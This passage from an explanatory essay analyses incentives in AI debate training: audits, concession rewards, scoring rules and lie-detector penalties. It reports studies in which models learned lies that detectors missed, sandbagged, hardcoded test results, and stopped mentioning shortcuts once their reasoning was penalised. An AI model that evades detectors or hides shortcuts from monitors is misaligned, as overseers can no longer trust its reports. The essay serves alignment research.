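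The audit has the same effect as a better judge, since it raises the truth's chance of beating a lie from p to p + d(1 − p). Above the threshold, honesty again strictly dominates lying.

A larger penalty lowers the chance of exposure needed to make lying unprofitable. If a liar loses L points when the experts catch it, that chance, d, has to exceed (1 − 2p)/(1 − 2p + L). The game stays zero-sum if the opponent receives those points. The table shows this threshold.

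| Judge sides with the truth | Exposed liar loses 1 point | Loses 2 points | Loses 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 29% | 17% | 4% |
| 20% | 38% | 23% | 6% |
| 10% | 44% | 29% | 7% |

Fines for people are limited by what they can pay. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that rewards for AI systems need not cost money and have no upper limit. This suggests that very rare audits with very large penalties would be enough to make truth the better reply. At p = 0.3, if experts expose one lie in 1,000, the penalty would need to be about 400 points.

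Training is unlikely to work that way. A model could tell 100 lies and still have a 90% chance of never being penalized, so in nearly all of its experience, lying would win. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so in a group of 16, a single score of −400 counts for little more than one of −10.

Large penalties also magnify the effect of the experts' mistakes. If the experts wrongly condemn one truthful answer in 100 and the penalty is 10 points, an honest debater loses an average of about 0.1 points per game. A debater can avoid this loss by giving answers too vague for anyone to call false, so large penalties may encourage evasion.

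The chance of exposure has to be above the threshold on every type of question that the debaters can recognise. In the earlier game with two types of question, the judge sided with the truth only 30% of the time on the harder type, and the debaters learned to lie on just those questions. If the experts always find the truth, investigating a random 29% of all debates is enough. If the trainer knows which questions are hard, the experts need to investigate only 29% of those, or about 9% of the total. But questions that judges get wrong are often difficult for experts too. If the experts recognise only half of the lies they investigate, they have to investigate 57% of the hard questions.

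An easier way to audit is to mix in questions whose answers the trainer already knows. This fails if the debaters can recognise those questions, because they can then answer them honestly and lie on the rest. The trainer also has to keep auditing after the lies have stopped, because otherwise lying would become advantageous again.

### Paying a debater to concede

In Kenton and colleagues' training game, the critic's reward was the share of votes against the writer, so it learned to object even to correct solutions. A fixed reward for conceding could change this. Suppose a false objection wins 20% of the votes on average and a true one wins 80%. If the reward for conceding is 0.5, or any other value between 0.2 and 0.8, the critic does best to concede when the solution is right and object when it is wrong. But if the judge can't tell false objections from true ones, both get the same reward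 on average, and no fixed reward for conceding can make the critic prefer to concede only when the solution is right.

The 0.5 reward for not objecting can also discourage true objections that are hard to explain. A critic that finds a real error but expects to win only 40% of the votes by pointing it out will take the 0.5 instead.

With this reward, the game is no longer zero-sum. The writer and critic share 1 point when the critic objects, but 1.5 points when it concedes and the judge accepts the solution, even if the solution is wrong. Training usually rewards each role separately, so the critic gains nothing from raising the writer's score. But if a model that played both roles learned to maximize their combined score, it would stop raising objections for the judge to consider.

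In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes another kind of non-zero-sum scoring to give a beaten debater a reason to concede. The judge rates each turn separately. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and its opponent loses 2. Concessions and unconvincing replies earn nothing. The debate may end after any turn, and the debaters keep their scores.

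Suppose a debater has just lost 2 points and has no honest reply. It can concede, or it can gain a point by inventing a rebuttal that convinces the judge. With probability s, the debate ends there and the debater keeps the point. Otherwise, an honest opponent exposes the rebuttal and the debater loses 2 more. The lie therefore earns 1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average, so conceding is better when s is below 1/2. If the debater lost only 1 point when exposed, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − s) = s on average and would always be better than conceding.

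### When silence pays better than exposing a lie

Demski's scoring depends on somebody being willing to expose lies. Suppose a debater notices a lie, and its objection would convince the judge with probability a but then be defeated by a false rebuttal with probability b. Objecting earns a − 2b on average, so the debater should object only if a is more than twice b. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, it does better to concede even though the judge would probably have accepted its objection, so an opponent that expects the concession can safely open with a lie.

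Demski quotes a related objection to non-zero-sum scoring from Vojtěch Kovařík. Suppose both debaters lose if the debate is inconclusive, and one of them finds a fatal flaw in the other's proposal that is hard to explain. By pointing it out, the debater would raise its own chance of winning by 5 percentage points but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. It would point out the flaw if confusion led to a draw, but not if confusion made both debaters lose. Kovařík expected almost any departure from zero-sum scoring to create a similar conflict between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' shared reward.

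In Demski's game, every successful rebuttal takes 2 points from one debater and gives the other only 1, so their combined score falls by 1. If convincing false rebuttals are always available, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by harming the other but both do better if neither does. Two debaters might then settle on conceding early.

Honest debaters also concede early because they have nothing to object to, so a trainer can't tell from short debates whether the debaters are honest or withholding objections. Short debates also give the models little practice at exposing lies.

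Demski later conceded, after a discussion with a reader, that there was little argument for preferring this scoring. If a liar can always find another convincing rebuttal, the judge cannot distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

Scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, as Barnes and Christiano did, is compatible with a zero-sum game if each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's. A debater then does best to report what it believes, provided that somebody eventually finds out the answer and the debater can't influence its opponent's score.

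But debaters usually also gain from persuading the judge. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) discusses how this stake in the decision conflicts with scoring rules. Suppose a debater thinks its claim is 70% likely to be true. It loses k times the square of the difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. With no other reward, its best report is 70%. Suppose a higher figure is more persuasive, so the debater also gains a reward equal to the probability it states. Its best report is then 0.7 + 1/(2k), which is 80% if k = 5 and 71% if k = 50. Increasing k, the weight on accuracy, reduces the exaggeration but never removes it entirely.

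If nobody can find out the answer, peer prediction can score one model's report by how well it predicts another's. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, a designer could use this approach to get each agent to report its aims and abilities honestly, and set a reward that cancels out any private gain from misbehaving. They assume that agents with different aims and abilities also have different beliefs about the other agents, and that rewards have no limit.

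Bergemann and colleagues present this result as a benchmark and say it is still unknown whether current AI systems have such sophisticated beliefs about each other. Two copies of one model might also hold much the same beliefs about each other whatever their aims, and the method would then have no differences in belief to use.

### Putting a lie detector in the reward

A trainer could also penalise lies with a lie detector, often a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. This doesn't suit a debate in which one side has to defend a false answer, because the trainer would be punishing that side for following the rules. Both players can be honest in the non-zero-sum game, which Demski counts as an advantage, so a trainer can penalise either one for lying.

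In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether such a penalty makes a model honest or teaches it to fool the detector. They built a data set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, a company's finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened recently. The app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users, but the deceptive answer denies any incident.

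Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on 5% of the conversations and used it to label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the detector missed earned 2, and a lie it caught earned −1. These rewards represent raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless a warning from the detector makes them check. Cundy and Gleave then trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters on the labels, using two algorithms. The table shows three of the results.

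| Training algorithm | Lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The detector caught 57% of lies, but its misses were not random, and the model could learn to tell the kinds of lie that passed, for 2 points each. If the detector had caught a random share t of all lies, lying would have earned 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the truth earns once t is above one third, so 57% would have been more than enough. The audit threshold has the same weakness as this calculation, because it assumes that a liar can't choose lies the auditor will miss.

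The change from honesty to lying was abrupt. With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses fixed pairs of answers, so the model has much less chance to explore than with GRPO. If 82% of lies are detected, the labels would favour the lie in about 17% of pairs, close to the 15% of answers in which the DPO model lied. The model seems to have copied the raters' average preference without learning which lies would go undetected.

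The penalty for moving away from the starting model also mattered, because that model was honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, every answer used the same cautious template about what "initial reports suggest", with a few details filled in. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

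Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of the relevant lies, strong penalties for moving away from an honest model, and algorithms that explore little. They also advise developers to keep a separate monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

Limiting exploration is a serious drawback in self-play, where debaters have to find winning honest arguments for themselves.

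A 90% detection rate may not be enough for stronger models, either. GRPO used a reward model that had learned from the detector's labels. Cundy and Gleave think the trained model stayed honest at high detection rates because the data contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn that such lies earned high rewards. A more capable reward model might need fewer examples. When they used a reward model that predicted the exact rewards, the trained model generally lied more.

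It is also doubtful that developers have detectors this good. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on instructed lies, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones.

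The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify that the models were lying. This favoured lies that such a detector could catch.

Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier detector. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, the detector caught 73% of lies. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, that rate would have been low enough for GRPO to teach the model to lie, although the two tests used different kinds of lie.

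In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the reward explicitly favoured undetected lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes a more realistic programming task, in which models learn to cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. When researchers train a model against a deception detector on this task, it may stay honest or learn to hide its deception.

### When admitting a shortcut costs more than taking it

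Google reported an accidental example of the same problem in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further results from Google's safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less.

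The model faced only a scorer, not a second player, but the incentive is the same. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point and loses 2 if the scorer notices it. The scorer notices every shortcut the model admits and one in five of the others. An admitted shortcut then loses 1 point overall, while a silent one gains 0.6 on average. If the penalty rises to 4 points, an admitted shortcut loses 3 points, but a silent one still gains 0.2. Silent shortcuts lose points on average only if the penalty is above 5, and any smaller penalty teaches the model to keep quiet about them. A debater that loses whenever it admits a flaw in its own argument has the same reason not to mention it.

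Penalties on written reasoning can still help for a while. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that agents became more capable and better aligned when the reward included a monitor of their reasoning and they trained against it only lightly. But Cundy and Gleave note that the model's reasoning also changed to avoid setting off the monitor. Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why.

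### Honest arguments chosen for another purpose

Even if honest play wins, the rules may leave a debater free to pursue other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, and that a debater may have its own reasons for choosing one of them. For example, a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that also leads the judge to believe neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge wasn't asked to decide.

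Penalties for lying don't prevent this, because every statement may be accurate. Holland and colleagues prove that it can happen in a version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states a probability at each step. Biases too small for Bob to challenge one at a time can add up over a long debate, and Alice can still win. As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge a consistent bias across several steps. This gives the judge more to check, and the guarantee covers only the kind of bias they studied.
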